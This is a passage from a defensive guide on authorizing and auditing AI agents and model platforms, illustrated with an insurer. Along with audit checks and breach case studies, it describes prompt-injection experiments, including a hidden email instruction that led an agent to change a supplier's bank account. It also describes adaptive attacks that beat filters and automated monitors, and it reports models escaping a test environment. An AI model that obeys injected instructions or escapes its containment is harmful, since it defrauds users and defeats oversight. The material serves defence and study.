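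Rules written in advance do worse when nobody can predict what a task will need. On 60 open-ended tasks with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent, which uses such rules, cut the rate of successful attacks from 37.8% to 1.7%. But the agent completed only 6.7% of tasks when there was no attack, compared with 53.3% without a defense. With KAIROS, the attack success rate was also 1.7%, and the agent completed 51.7% of tasks when there was no attack. Under attack, it completed only 37.1% with KAIROS, compared with 55.5% without a defense, because later steps often depended on actions that KAIROS was still holding.

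#### Limiting which tools an agent can call

A simpler method is to give the agent only the tools its task requires. Alhindi did this with seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose security properties researchers have proved mathematically for certain configurations. Each agent runs in its own compartment, and the kernel blocks calls to any tool the agent lacks permission to use.

In AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks, the limits cut the attack success rate from 48% to 7%. The kernel refused 2,095 calls to forbidden functions. When there was no attack, task completion fell from 68% to 58%. Alhindi found that this drop wasn't statistically significant, but a test with only 37 tasks could easily miss a real decline.

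All the attacks that still succeeded used functions that the user's task needed. In about half of them, the agent needed to send money to pay a bill, and the attack used the same function to pay the attacker. When Alhindi replaced the model with a script that tried everything an attacker could want, the kernel still blocked 73% of the attacks, and the rest again used only permitted functions.

These figures probably overstate the protection in normal use, because Alhindi took each task's permissions from the benchmark's own solution. A company usually has to grant permissions before it knows exactly what users will ask. The prototype also ran on an emulated computer that the proofs don't cover. Any limit depends on the software that enforces it. Alhindi reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment through a flaw in the only program that connected it to the outside.

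A company can have a model choose the tools for each task, but the results vary widely. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated published results for such a filter with GPT-4o. The filter allowed 6.5% of attacks and left task completion about the same, at 69.7%. In *The Same Zero* (2026), the same kind of filter stopped every attack on AgentDojo's banking tasks with a DeepSeek model, but task completion fell from 86.6% to 25.0%. The insurer should therefore test a filter on its own tasks before relying on it.

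#### Newer models and better attacks

Most of these tests used models from 2024 or 2025. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two 2026 models with no added defence resisted AgentDojo's standard attack in all 20 banking cases. Adding a strict list of permitted actions reduced task completion from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient.

Outside limits are still needed because attackers can adapt. *AutoDojo* (2026) rewrites attacks to get past a particular defence. On DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter that looks for malicious text stopped all the standard attacks, but 8.2% of the rewritten ones succeeded. Adaptive attacks also got past some limits on actions. In the test by Hempel and colleagues, 8.8% succeeded against KAIROS and 7.7% against Progent, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent.

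A specific request, such as "pay this invoice for £200 to our usual supplier", is also safer than an open-ended one, such as "do whatever this letter asks". In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when the user specified the task fully and 66.7% when the user left the most to the agent.

#### Teams of agents

Agents that are safe individually can be dangerous together. Under Meta's "Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads untrusted text, it can reach private data, and it can change something or send information out. Alhindi built a team of five agents that pays a company's suppliers, and each agent followed the rule. But the agent that read email passed text to others that could see private records and act.

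Alhindi then sent the team an email with a hidden instruction to change a supplier's bank account. In 40 runs, the instruction reached the coordinating agent 23 times, and the agent changed the account seven times. No money went to the attacker in these runs, but later payments to that supplier would have gone to the wrong account. Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that extracts only fields such as the invoice number and total. In another 40 runs, the instruction never reached any agent.

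This fix works only where a few predefined fields are enough. An agent that summarizes a policyholder's letter must read the whole text, so the insurer should instead limit what that agent, and any agent it passes text to, can read or do.

### Approving each action or fixing permissions in advance

Many applications ask the user to approve an agent's risky actions. This works only if people read these requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 47.7% of survey respondents believed they read the requests carefully.

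Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers. During a session with a coding agent, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to show a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

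Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most approval requests with its automated check, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers may also have been less careful than usual, because a mistake in the test environment wouldn't damage their own projects. Even so, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is large enough that the insurer shouldn't treat a user's approval as strong protection.

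In normal use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. Most of the commands are probably harmless, and people may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, the difference suggests that people pay more attention when they have only a few decisions to make and understand them.

Approval requests often don't show what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent take any action without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect. A request to run a file called "setup.py", for example, looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains.

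Letting users write their own rules doesn't necessarily help. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without a professional software background as they supervised a simulated agent that took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, another used automated review, and a third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

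The group that set rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than the group that approved each action, by 20.1 percentage points. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went through in this group, people had approved 133 individually, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The study is therefore evidence against rules that postpone the decision, but it provides little evidence about firm rules set by someone who knows the task.

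Automated review avoids fatigue, but it can miss attacks. Anthropic's improved check still missed 7% of a set of attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to defeat it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Fixed permissions give more dependable protection against actions that an agent never needs, because they work equally well on the first request and the thousandth. They are weaker when an action is sometimes legitimate. Alhindi's agents could pay an attacker because they had permission to pay bills, while the strict list in *aiAuthZ* blocked a legitimate payment to a new recipient. A rule that allows payments to known recipients and requires a person's approval for new ones would address both problems. Approval would rarely be needed, and the person could check the recipient's details first.

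For Erin's agent, the insurer could combine the methods like this:

| Action | Control |
|---|---|
| Read the monthly pay summary | Allowed when someone in the payroll office asks |
| Read individual pay records | Never allowed |
| Email the summary to the usual accountant | Allowed |
| Email the summary to anyone else | A payroll manager approves the named recipient and document |
| Change an employee's bank details | Never allowed |

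If an agent may email only certain recipients, the email tool must enforce that limit, because the model may not follow its instructions. The request for the user's approval should also take the recipient's address directly from the pending email, because a compromised agent could describe a stranger as the user's usual accountant.

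## Auditing whether authorization works

The insurer has decided which tools Erin's agent may use, who may read the claims files and who may release a model. An audit tests whether the software enforces those decisions. Even good documentation isn't enough to show this, because an administrator may have granted access outside the approval process, or a program may skip the permission check.

### Five checks for model providers

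The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) set out five checks for the "Authorization Mechanisms" control. The checks also suit the insurer's fraud model, because the Alliance counts companies that develop fine-tuned models as model providers. The left column below contains the Alliance's checks. The other two columns are suggestions, because the Alliance doesn't specify which evidence should pass.

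| What the auditor checks | Convincing evidence | Evidence that proves less than it seems to |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model, updating it or changing its output requires authorization | The platform's record of every run and change, each matched to an approval | A written policy and an approval form |
| Only approved identities can access sensitive training data or parameter settings | Everyone and everything that has access under all the policies combined, compared with the owner's approvals | The membership list of one group |
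| Model repositories have access control lists | The entries on each list, and a search for copies elsewhere | A screenshot showing that a list exists |
| The system logs authorization decisions about model use | Known test requests, both allowed and refused, that turn up in the log | A long log of successful requests |
| Someone periodically validates which permissions each role has | Permissions that reviewers removed and that no longer work | A signed review form |

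An approval form doesn't prove that staff need permission to train a model, because someone with an API key may be able to start a run without using the form. The auditor should therefore start with the platform's record of training runs and look for the approval for each one, since starting with the approvals would miss unapproved runs. The auditor should also check model deployments, exports and deletions, because a wrongly authorized export could harm the insurer more than a wrongly authorized training run.

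One group's membership list leaves out service identities, groups inside other groups, and any access that the bucket's own policy grants. In the insurer's case, the list could be correct even if the bucket policy admits the platform provider's whole account.

An access control list on a model repository, where a company stores the versions of its models, gives little protection if one of its entries is "all staff" or if someone has left a copy of the weights in a backup or a personal folder. An auditor can find exact copies by searching for the cryptographic fingerprint of the weights file. This search misses copies that someone has compressed or converted to another format, so the auditor should also look for unexplained large files.

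The Alliance tells auditors to confirm that model providers log failures as well as successes, store logs in a form that nobody can overwrite where feasible, and record who reads them. An auditor can make ten requests that should succeed and ten that should fail, note the times, and then look for all twenty in the logs. Each entry should identify the requester, the tenant, the action, the resource and the result.

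A manager can approve 400 permission sets in ten minutes, so a completed role review doesn't prove that anyone checked the permissions. To test whether reviewers pay attention, an administrator could add a few harmless but unnecessary permissions beforehand and count how many the reviewers remove. Periodic reviews also miss identities that exist only briefly. Cloudflare's *The Agent Access Model* argues that quarterly reviews suit human staff, but that large numbers of short-lived agents need a system that enforces least privilege in real time and leaves an audit trail. Cloudflare sells access-control services, but the argument is sound, because an agent that runs for five minutes in February will be gone before a review in March. The auditor therefore has to examine the rule that gave the agent its permissions.

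### Checks for the other companies

The Alliance wrote different checks for each role. Those for cloud providers come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)*, and those for application providers from the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026):

| Subject | Cloud provider | Application provider |
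|---|---|---|
| Limits on access | Least privilege for AI workloads, and conditions on access to sensitive AI services | Documented rules for granting, changing and revoking access, enforced by role or attribute |
| Logs | Every grant and denial of access | Denied attempts, which staff review regularly |
| Changes | Regular reviews to stop permissions from accumulating | Approval for each change to the rules, and reviews when people's jobs change |
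| Automated checks | Analyzers that flag misconfigured policies | None |

Only the application provider's checks require someone to read the refused requests. Repeated refusals may come from an intruder or from an employee whose permissions are too narrow. But requests that the application wrongly allowed won't appear among the refusals. If Dana can open claims from the southern branch when she shouldn't, those requests all succeed, so the application's auditor needs to examine successful requests too.

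A cloud provider's auditor cannot tell whether the insurer's employees have more permissions than their work requires, because only the insurer can judge what that work requires.

For platform providers, the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* add checks that every stage of an automated process controls access and that temporary privileges end automatically. For customers like the insurer, the Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* cover who may see a model's outputs and who may use them for sensitive decisions such as financial approvals.

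An auditor who uses the wrong guide can reach the wrong conclusion. In its guide for model providers, the Alliance wants only senior engineers or governance staff to authorize changes to a model's output. The insurer's claims supervisors would fail that standard, although correcting a fraud score after talking to a policyholder is part of their job. In its guide for customers, the Alliance looks instead for signed approvals of such business changes.

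### Reviewing a sample of grants

A company may have thousands of grants, each giving one identity one permission. An auditor can select some at random and ask whether the owner approved each one and whether the holder still needs it. If a share *p* of all grants is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong grant is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 5% of grants wrong, a sample of 59 misses all of them with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. The chance of finding at least one is therefore about 95%. Rarer errors need much larger samples:

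| Share of grants that are wrong | Sample needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These figures assume the auditor recognizes every wrong grant. If the auditor recognizes only four in five, the chance of finding one in a sample of 59 falls to 91%.

A clean sample can also miss many errors. If the insurer has 5,000 grants and the auditor checks 59 and finds nothing wrong, the true error rate is probably below 5%, but more than 200 grants could still be wrong.

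Sampling is a poor way to look for a single dangerous mistake. Suppose one of the 5,000 grants is wrong, and it lets a contractor export the fraud model. A sample of 59 grants has a 1.2% chance of including it. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would need to examine 4,750 grants.

The better approach is to check every high-risk grant and sample the rest. If 120 of the grants allow someone to export weights, change training data or assign roles, the auditor can examine all 120 and a random 59 of the others. Those 179 grants are certain to include the contractor's. This works only if the company has classified its grants correctly. For example, the platform provider's reporting program had permission to read files to measure storage, which looks routine but covers every bucket.

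The list the auditor samples from also has to be complete. A list from the company's request system leaves out grants that an administrator made directly. For model development, the Alliance tells auditors to compare the inventory of models with training logs, repositories and deployment systems before they choose a sample. Auditors can use the same method for grants, taking the list from the cloud provider's identity system. The Alliance asks for a "representative sample" of models but doesn't suggest a size.

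### Attempting requests that should fail

Reviewing grants shows which permissions administrators wrote. To test whether the enforcement point applies them, the auditor has to send requests that the permission table forbids.

For each request that should be refused, the auditor needs to test a similar one that should succeed. Otherwise, a failure caused by an expired token or a misspelled file name could be mistaken for evidence that authorization works. For the fine-tuning job, the auditor could read an invented claim from the training bucket and then try to overwrite it with the same credential. If the read succeeds and the write fails, the permissions probably blocked the write.

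The auditor should also try every route to the same function, because a restriction on the website may not apply to an API key, as with Anthropic's Limited Developer role. HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, lists three routes to a production model: programming interfaces, the AI application, and tools such as agents and plugins.

Nobody can test every combination of identity, action and resource by hand. With 12 identities, 40 actions and 30 resources, there are already 14,400 combinations, before counting conditions such as the time of day. Software can send many of these requests automatically, but letting it try to delete models in live use would be reckless. A test copy of the system is safer, although its policies may differ from the real ones.

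A refusal shows only that the system blocked that request at that moment. The insurer should keep its tests and run them again whenever a policy changes. When an audit finds a request that wrongly succeeds, the insurer should repeat it after the repair. The Alliance likewise expects model providers to retest after fixing a problem.

### A cross-tenant test

The insurer also needs to know whether another customer of the platform could reach its data. To test this without involving a real competitor, it can get the platform provider's written consent and then open two test tenants, A and B. Tenant A holds invented claims, a small model fine-tuned on them and a scanned invoice in a separate cloud account. Tenant B is an ordinary customer with full permissions in its own space.

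The Alliance lists four ways one tenant might bypass the boundary: access to models, customization such as fine-tuning, queries, and reuse of stored files such as models. The requests below cover all four and add the confused deputy attack. Tenant B sends each request with its own valid credential.

| Request from tenant B | Expected result | Likely cause if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Query A's model by its identifier | The platform refuses | The platform checks that the requester is a customer, but not which one |
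| Fine-tune a model on A's claims | The platform refuses before the job starts | The job's service identity can read every tenant's files |
| Use A's model as the starting point for new training | The platform refuses | The platform ignores who owns the starting model |
| Export A's weights | The platform refuses | The export function doesn't check ownership |
| Replace the model that A's application uses | The platform refuses | Permission to deploy isn't limited to one tenant |
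| Enter A's cloud role on B's settings page and process A's invoice | The cloud provider refuses to issue a credential | The role's trust policy lacks the external ID, or the platform lets tenants choose it |
| Open the log of A's last training job | The platform refuses | Anyone who knows the job number can read the log |
| Ask a question that A has just asked about an invented claim | The answer contains nothing from A's files | The tenants share saved answers or a search index |

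Some platforms return "not found" when a tenant requests a resource that belongs to another tenant. This sensibly hides whether the resource exists, but a wrong identifier would produce the same response. The auditor should therefore repeat the request as the tenant that owns the resource to confirm that the identifier was right.

The platform's log should show that tenant B made all these requests, and the requests should raise an alert, since the Alliance expects model providers to detect unauthorized activity between tenants. If the platform blocks every request without raising an alert, a real attacker would have plenty of time to find one that works.

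Passing this test doesn't show what the platform's own engineers can reach, or whether an intruder could break through the software that keeps tenants' processes apart. It also doesn't show whether users within one tenant can open records they shouldn't. To check that, the auditor needs to log in with a test account at the northern branch and try to open a southern claim.

### Analysing every request a policy allows

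Software can also check policies mathematically, without sending any requests. It translates the policies into a logical formula and searches for a request *r* that meets two conditions:

allowed(r) and not intended(r)

Here *allowed* means what the policies permit, and *intended* is a rule that the insurer writes, such as "only the fine-tuning role may read the training bucket". If the policies permit a request that breaks this rule, the software gives it as an example. The software can also prove that no such request exists.

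This analysis would have caught the two policies that were each reasonable but together exposed the training bucket. The insurer can't see the platform provider's policies, so the analysis should assume they allow everything. The software would quickly produce a counterexample in which some other program in the platform's account reads a claims file. After the insurer changes its policy to name only the fine-tuning role, no counterexample remains, whatever the platform provider permits.

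The advantage over testing grows with the number of conditions. With 30 conditions, there are more than a billion possible situations. The software can often rule out large groups of them at once, but some policies are too complicated for it to finish analyzing, and others use features it can't represent.

The Alliance expects cloud providers to have analyzers that flag misconfigured policies, but a general-purpose analyzer detects only common mistakes, such as a bucket that is open to the public. For the analyzer to flag a policy that lets a storage-reporting program read claims, the insurer has to write a rule forbidding it.

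The proof covers only the policies in the formula. If the application's code decides whether Dana may open a claim, analysing the storage policies won't reveal a mistake in that code. It also can't detect that someone recorded the wrong branch for Dana, or that a request can reach the data by a path with no enforcement point. The insurer should analyse its storage and role policies whenever they change, use refusal tests for the application's code, and use sampling to check whether people still need the access they have.

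### What one company can learn about another

The insurer can run these tests on its own systems and, with permission, on parts of the platform. For everything else it has to rely on evidence from its suppliers:

| Evidence | What the insurer can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audit report | Which controls an auditor tested over a stated period, and which failed | Systems outside the audit's scope, and later changes |
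| Certificate | That the company met a standard when an assessor examined it | The individual permissions and usually the test results |
| Shared logs | Recorded requests that affected the insurer's data | Anything that the supplier didn't record or share |
| Hardware attestation | Which program a particular machine was running | Whether the program's access rules are right, and whether copies of the weights exist elsewhere |

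Auditors also use the word "attestation" for their own signed reports, so a supplier that offers "attestations" may not mean evidence from hardware.

Audit reports differ in which systems they cover. In a SOC 2 Type II report, a common type, an independent auditor describes how well a service company's controls worked over several months. The Alliance tells auditors to confirm that such reports cover a model provider's training environments, data pipelines and deployment systems. For application providers, it also tells them to check whether AI-specific risks were in scope and whether the underlying cloud systems were audited separately. A platform provider's report can exclude the cloud provider, in which case the insurer needs a report from each.

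Certificates differ widely in what they cover. AIUC-1 certifies the security of AI agents but leaves general IT and cloud security to other standards. Bregkou reports that AIUC-1 doesn't cover 104 of the Matrix's 247 controls at all, 97 of them general controls that it omits on purpose. A supplier with only this certificate may be running a well-tested agent on infrastructure that no auditor has examined.

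The Cloud Security Alliance's own scheme, STAR for AI, has two levels. At Level 1, a company publishes its own answers to the Matrix questionnaire. Level 2 requires a third-party audit. The Alliance also offers an optional service that uses AI to score questionnaire answers for its general cloud scheme. The service evaluates only what the company submits, so a high score does not replace inspecting the systems.

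Shared logs are the most direct of these sources, and the insurer can test them by making known requests and checking that the logs record them. The Alliance wants cloud providers to give customers access to the logs that concern them, or a secure way to export those logs. The companies' clocks must also agree for the insurer to follow a request from one company to the next.

Some of this evidence would reveal little about the platform provider's reporting program. A certificate wouldn't mention it. An auditor who sampled permissions would probably have missed it, and a report for a period that ended in March couldn't cover a program that the developer wrote in May. Attestation would confirm that the machine was running the program as written, including its excessive access. The insurer would have the best chance of noticing the program in its own storage log. If that log records file reads,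 it would show an unfamiliar identity from the platform's account, but only after the program had read the file.

The Alliance recommends that customers judge whether a provider separates tenants well enough for the sensitivity of their data, and reassess when the service or the data changes. The insurer could accept a certificate for a tool that drafts marketing text, but for the claims files it should ask for the full audit report and the right to run the cross-tenant test.

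### The misplaced checks for agents

The four audit steps for model providers under the Matrix's "Agent Access Restriction" control, which concerns agents' tools, are about something else. They tell the auditor to check:

- whether the provider links users' identities to training securely and can undo the link
- whether users consented before the provider trained on sensitive or identifiable data
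- whether the model could expose people whose identities the provider has since revoked
- whether retraining can remove those people's records

These are reasonable privacy checks, but none concerns an agent's tools. An auditor who followed them literally could pass an agent that can change every employee's bank details, if the consent records were in order.

The guides for cloud providers, platform providers and customers have the same problem, with slightly different text about consent and identity. The Cloud Security Alliance's implementation guidance for model providers does cover agents' tools under this control, so the problem is probably an editing error in the audit guides.

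Only the application provider's guide has audit steps about agents. These steps cover who may configure and run an agent, how the company stores the agent's credentials, and whether it logs the agent's actions. But they don't include comparing the tools an agent can call with the tools it needs, which is the control's main requirement.

The Alliance doesn't appear to have corrected the error. It released the model providers' guide on June 22, 2026, and Bregkou's account of version 1.1 the following month mentions no correction. No later edition seems to have appeared. The Alliance could have changed the web page without announcing it, so an auditor should read the current text before relying on it.

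The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICM Auditing Guidelines*, which opened the auditing steps to public review in 2025, describes them as "not exhaustive or prescriptive". The authorization checks are a useful list of subjects to examine, but they give no sample sizes and don't explicitly include attempting a forbidden request, so two auditors could follow them faithfully and do very different amounts of work.

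The Matrix's annex on catastrophic AI risks may provide more precise methods. According to THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026), the Alliance planned to develop validation protocols between October and December 2026 and begin pilot assessments in the first half of 2027. The annex may not cover everyday permissions, such as a payroll agent's.

Until the Alliance fixes the steps, an auditor can write suitable ones from the control itself. For Erin's agent, the auditor would list every tool it can call, compare the list with the insurer's rules, and then try to read an individual pay record, change an employee's bank details and email the summary to a new address. The first two requests should fail, and the third should wait for a payroll manager. The auditor should send all three requests directly to the tools, using the agent's credential and Erin's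 test account. If the auditor only asked the agent to do these things, the model might decline, and the test would not show whether the payroll service would have blocked the requests.

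## Finding and containing an authorization failure

Audits miss some wrong permissions, and a thief can steal a credential whose permissions are correct. In either case, the insurer has to stop the access, work out how far it went and warn the other companies, usually before anyone knows how the intruder got in.

### The first hours of a response

Suppose the insurer's storage log shows the platform provider's storage-reporting program reading claims files at three in the morning, from an internet address that nobody recognizes. The response has five steps:

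1. Revoke or block the credential. Copy the logs to a place the intruder can't reach, but don't delay the revocation for this.
2. List everything the credential could reach, including other credentials.
3. Establish what the intruder did reach.
4. Tell the companies up and down the chain, without waiting for step 3 to finish.
5. Repair the cause, issue new credentials and repeat the suspicious request to confirm that it now fails.

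The insurer can't revoke this credential because it belongs to the platform provider, but the insurer can add an explicit denial for that program to the bucket's policy. The storage service checks the policy on every request, so the denial also blocks tokens that haven't expired. The platform provider should then disable the program's identity and look for credentials that the intruder created, since these would still work after the identity is disabled.

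The second step takes several rounds, because files often contain credentials that open other systems:

| Round | Credential | What it opens | Further credentials found there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reporting program's | The training bucket | An API key for the document-scanning company, left in a claims file |
| 2 | The scanning company's key | Three years of scanned invoices | A password for a repair shop's website |
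| 3 | The repair shop's password | Repair estimates | None |

The search ends when a round turns up no new credentials. The insurer should have every credential on the list replaced, even if the logs suggest that the intruder never found it, because replacing one usually costs much less than a second theft.

Logs can then narrow the list to what the intruder took. Some storage services record individual reads only if the customer has turned on read logging. Without those records, the insurer has to assume the intruder copied every file in the bucket.

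The warning to other companies should identify the credential, the time of the first known misuse and the addresses it came from, so that each can search its own logs. The insurer should send it at once to the platform provider and the scanning company, and also to the model provider if the credential could read weights. The insurer can notify policyholders slightly later, once it knows which of their records are involved, unless a legal deadline requires earlier notice.

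### Why stolen credentials are hard to spot

A request with a stolen credential passes every check, so the log never shows it as a refusal. The remaining evidence is a change in how the credential is used.

Software can look for unusual behaviour, but false alarms quickly outnumber real ones. Suppose the insurer's systems make 200,000 requests a day and the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000. Staff then get 200 false alarms a day. If an intruder makes 50 requests in one day and the detector catches half of them, only 25 of that day's 225 alarms (11%) are real.

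#### Two stolen model keys

Read and McCarthy (2026), in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, traced the theft of two companies' keys for AI models to a breach at a supplier. Both keys followed the same pattern at first. The table continues with the one whose later use Read and McCarthy describe in detail:

| Time | What the thieves did | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Within 30 minutes of the theft | Sent one request to a model from a home internet connection | The supplier's servers had previously been the key's main users |
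| The following days | Sent 14 to 120 requests a day | An unfamiliar program was using the key |
| Four days after the first request | Tried one request on each of many models, from dozens of addresses | The requests went to models from many different developers |
| The next 30 hours or so | Sent about 800,000 requests | The volume |

The last stage averaged about 27,000 requests an hour, or 640,000 a day. This was more than 5,000 times the earlier maximum, so it would have triggered almost any volume alarm. But an alarm set to detect only large increases would have missed the requests made over the previous four days.

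The change of network is a better sign because it was there from the first request. It also produces few false alarms for programs because, unlike employees who travel, they usually run on the same servers every day. The insurer can even have the platform refuse its application's key when a request comes from any other network. The thieves' test would then have failed, unless they had sent it through the supplier's own servers.

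In the last two stages, the requests on the two keys no longer necessarily matched, but during the quiet days they ran about a minute apart. The provider received both sets of requests and could have noticed this, but neither company could have noticed it from its own records.

The key's permissions also made the theft more profitable. The key worked for nearly every model the thieves tried and let them send requests to data centres around the world. Because they spread their requests this way, only about 6% hit the provider's rate limits. A key limited to one model in one region would have been worth less. Read and McCarthy work for Wiz, which sells cloud security, and chose these cases as examples, so other thieves may behave differently.

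Decoy credentials are another way to detect a theft. The insurer could leave a fake API key in the training bucket and raise an alert if anyone tries to use it. No legitimate program has a reason to use the key, so false alarms would be very rare. Thieves who test stolen keys within half an hour would trigger the alert quickly.

#### Stolen access and large bills

Thieves who steal access to a model often resell it and leave the victim with the bill, a practice known as LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on its Mandiant unit's work for affected companies. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and that the total at some organizations reached $1 million before they cut off access. The victims were finance, retail, technology and transport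 organizations in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. These are the worst cases, and an average victim probably loses much less.

Google also found that attackers are specializing, with some groups breaking in and others reselling the access. The company that discovers the bill may therefore be dealing with people who know nothing about the original theft. Stopping the misuse doesn't close the route the first group used to get in.

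A loss of $100,000 a day is more than $4,000 an hour, so checking the bill each morning is too slow. A spending limit works better if it stops requests instead of just sending an email. If the insurer normally spends $200 a day on fraud scores, a limit of $1,000 leaves room for a busy day and caps the loss. But a thief who reaches the limit also stops the insurer's own scoring, so staff need a way to review claims without the scores.

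Customers sometimes notice such thefts before the supplier has worked out their extent. After a breach at Braintrust, which stores customers' keys for AI services, the company confirmed that one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious spikes in use, according to SecurityWeek. Braintrust told customers to replace their keys and check the timestamps to confirm that the new keys had been saved.

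### The two breaches at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI corresponds to the platform provider in the insurer's example. It runs and fine-tunes models for more than 10,000 customers. Intruders got into its systems twice in October 2026.

#### The theft of customers' secrets

On October 6, Fireworks found that an outsider was using its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a summary of the company's bulletins, reports that the intruder used the credentials to read the settings of evaluation jobs, which test how well a model performs. Some customers had stored API keys and tokens in those settings. These customers may have given Fireworks only the access it needed, but the intruder now had the same access.

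When Fireworks published its first bulletin on October 9, it had no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models, datasets, training data or the traffic to and from models. It has not explained how someone first obtained the internal credentials.

#### Entry through the cloud provider

On October 23, intruders broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day, they used that access to reach the machines and run their own job, which exposed more customer data. 杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks detected this intrusion the same day and has seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since October 25.

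Fireworks said in a November 9 update that the full losses included billing details and, for a limited number of customers, secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the second breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

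News reports disagree about when the datasets and weights were lost. Claims Journal attributes the loss to the early October breach, while KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) places it on October 24. If Claims Journal is right, Fireworks' early statement about having no evidence was incomplete, because the theft had already happened. Customers who relied on that statement would have lost a month in which they could have replaced credentials stored in their datasets.

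#### Who could have stopped each step

| Step | Company best placed to stop it | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider uses Fireworks' internal credentials | Fireworks | Accept them only from approved machines |
| These credentials open many customers' secrets | Fireworks | Let each job's identity read only its own customer's secrets |
| The stolen keys work in customers' systems | The customers | Limit each key to one task and to Fireworks' network |
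| Intruders enter the hosting company | The cloud provider | Depends on a cause that Fireworks has not described |
| Development machines lead to customer data | Fireworks | Give those machines no route or permission to reach it |
| The data is still there to steal | Fireworks and its customers | Send less, and delete it after each job |

The insurer can learn the most from the fifth step. Fireworks couldn't control the cloud provider's security, but it could decide what someone in control of a development machine could reach. Development machines tend to have looser controls than live systems because engineers need them to try out unfinished code. An audit of the live service alone would miss these machines.

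Fireworks later removed excess privileges, replaced credentials, blocked the creation of unauthorized ones and restricted the paths between its networks. It also suspended customers' ability to upload and download datasets themselves for batch processing and training. Customers temporarily lost a useful function, but the suspension also prevented an intruder with a stolen customer credential from using it.

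### How the losses spread to customers

Uber, Cursor and Notion each traced its own incident to Fireworks. David cautions that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three.

#### Uber

Uber had built a separate cloud environment for sharing data with Fireworks. On October 7, someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data there without setting off Uber's alerts. Lilly (2026), in *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses*, reports that more than 149,000 people were affected.

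Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on October 6, one day before this theft, but did not notify Uber until October 9. Uber then cut the data connections. A warning on October 6 might have prevented the loss. Fireworks may not have known that day that Uber's data was at risk, but it could have warned every customer whose credentials it held and confirmed the details later.

The separate environment probably limited the damage, since the stolen credentials gave access only to what Uber had put there. Uber could also have restricted the credentials to Fireworks' network addresses, or left out the licence data if the work didn't require it. Deccan Chronicle's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen In Data Breach* (2026) reports that the investigation had established by October 13 that the intruder had accessed Uber's data. Uber filed notices with state attorneys general on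 November 10.

#### Cursor

Cursor makes a program for writing code with AI. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* describes how one read-only key eventually let an intruder publish malicious software:

1. The intruder obtained a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and copied records of coding sessions from a shared storage bucket.
2. A few of these records contained credentials that Cursor had failed to remove. The intruder used them to get into outside software services that Cursor's staff used.
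3. Those services gave access to archived source code, customer support messages and more credentials.
4. On October 29, the intruder used one of the stolen credentials to place altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the store from which Cursor's users download add-ons.

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours, and at most 5,000 users may have received it. An auditor who looked only at the original key would have rated it low-risk because it couldn't change anything, but the risk came from the bucket's contents. Scanning the records for credentials before sharing them would have broken the chain at its second step. Cursor was responsible for that scan because it owned the bucket and chose what went into it.

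Cursor's own monitoring detected the intrusion, though the company doesn't give the date. Cursor disabled the key and replaced the exposed credentials, starting with the most dangerous, and then replaced all credentials in its internal systems as a precaution. It temporarily shut down more services than the evidence required, which disrupted some features. It also asked the companies that had issued customers' exposed keys to revoke them, which protected customers who were slow to read its emails. The last activity Cursor saw from the intruder was a blocked attempt on November 1.

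#### Notion

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, used Fireworks to run models and to sort users' AI chats by topic for a feature called Insights. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives a dated account of the response:

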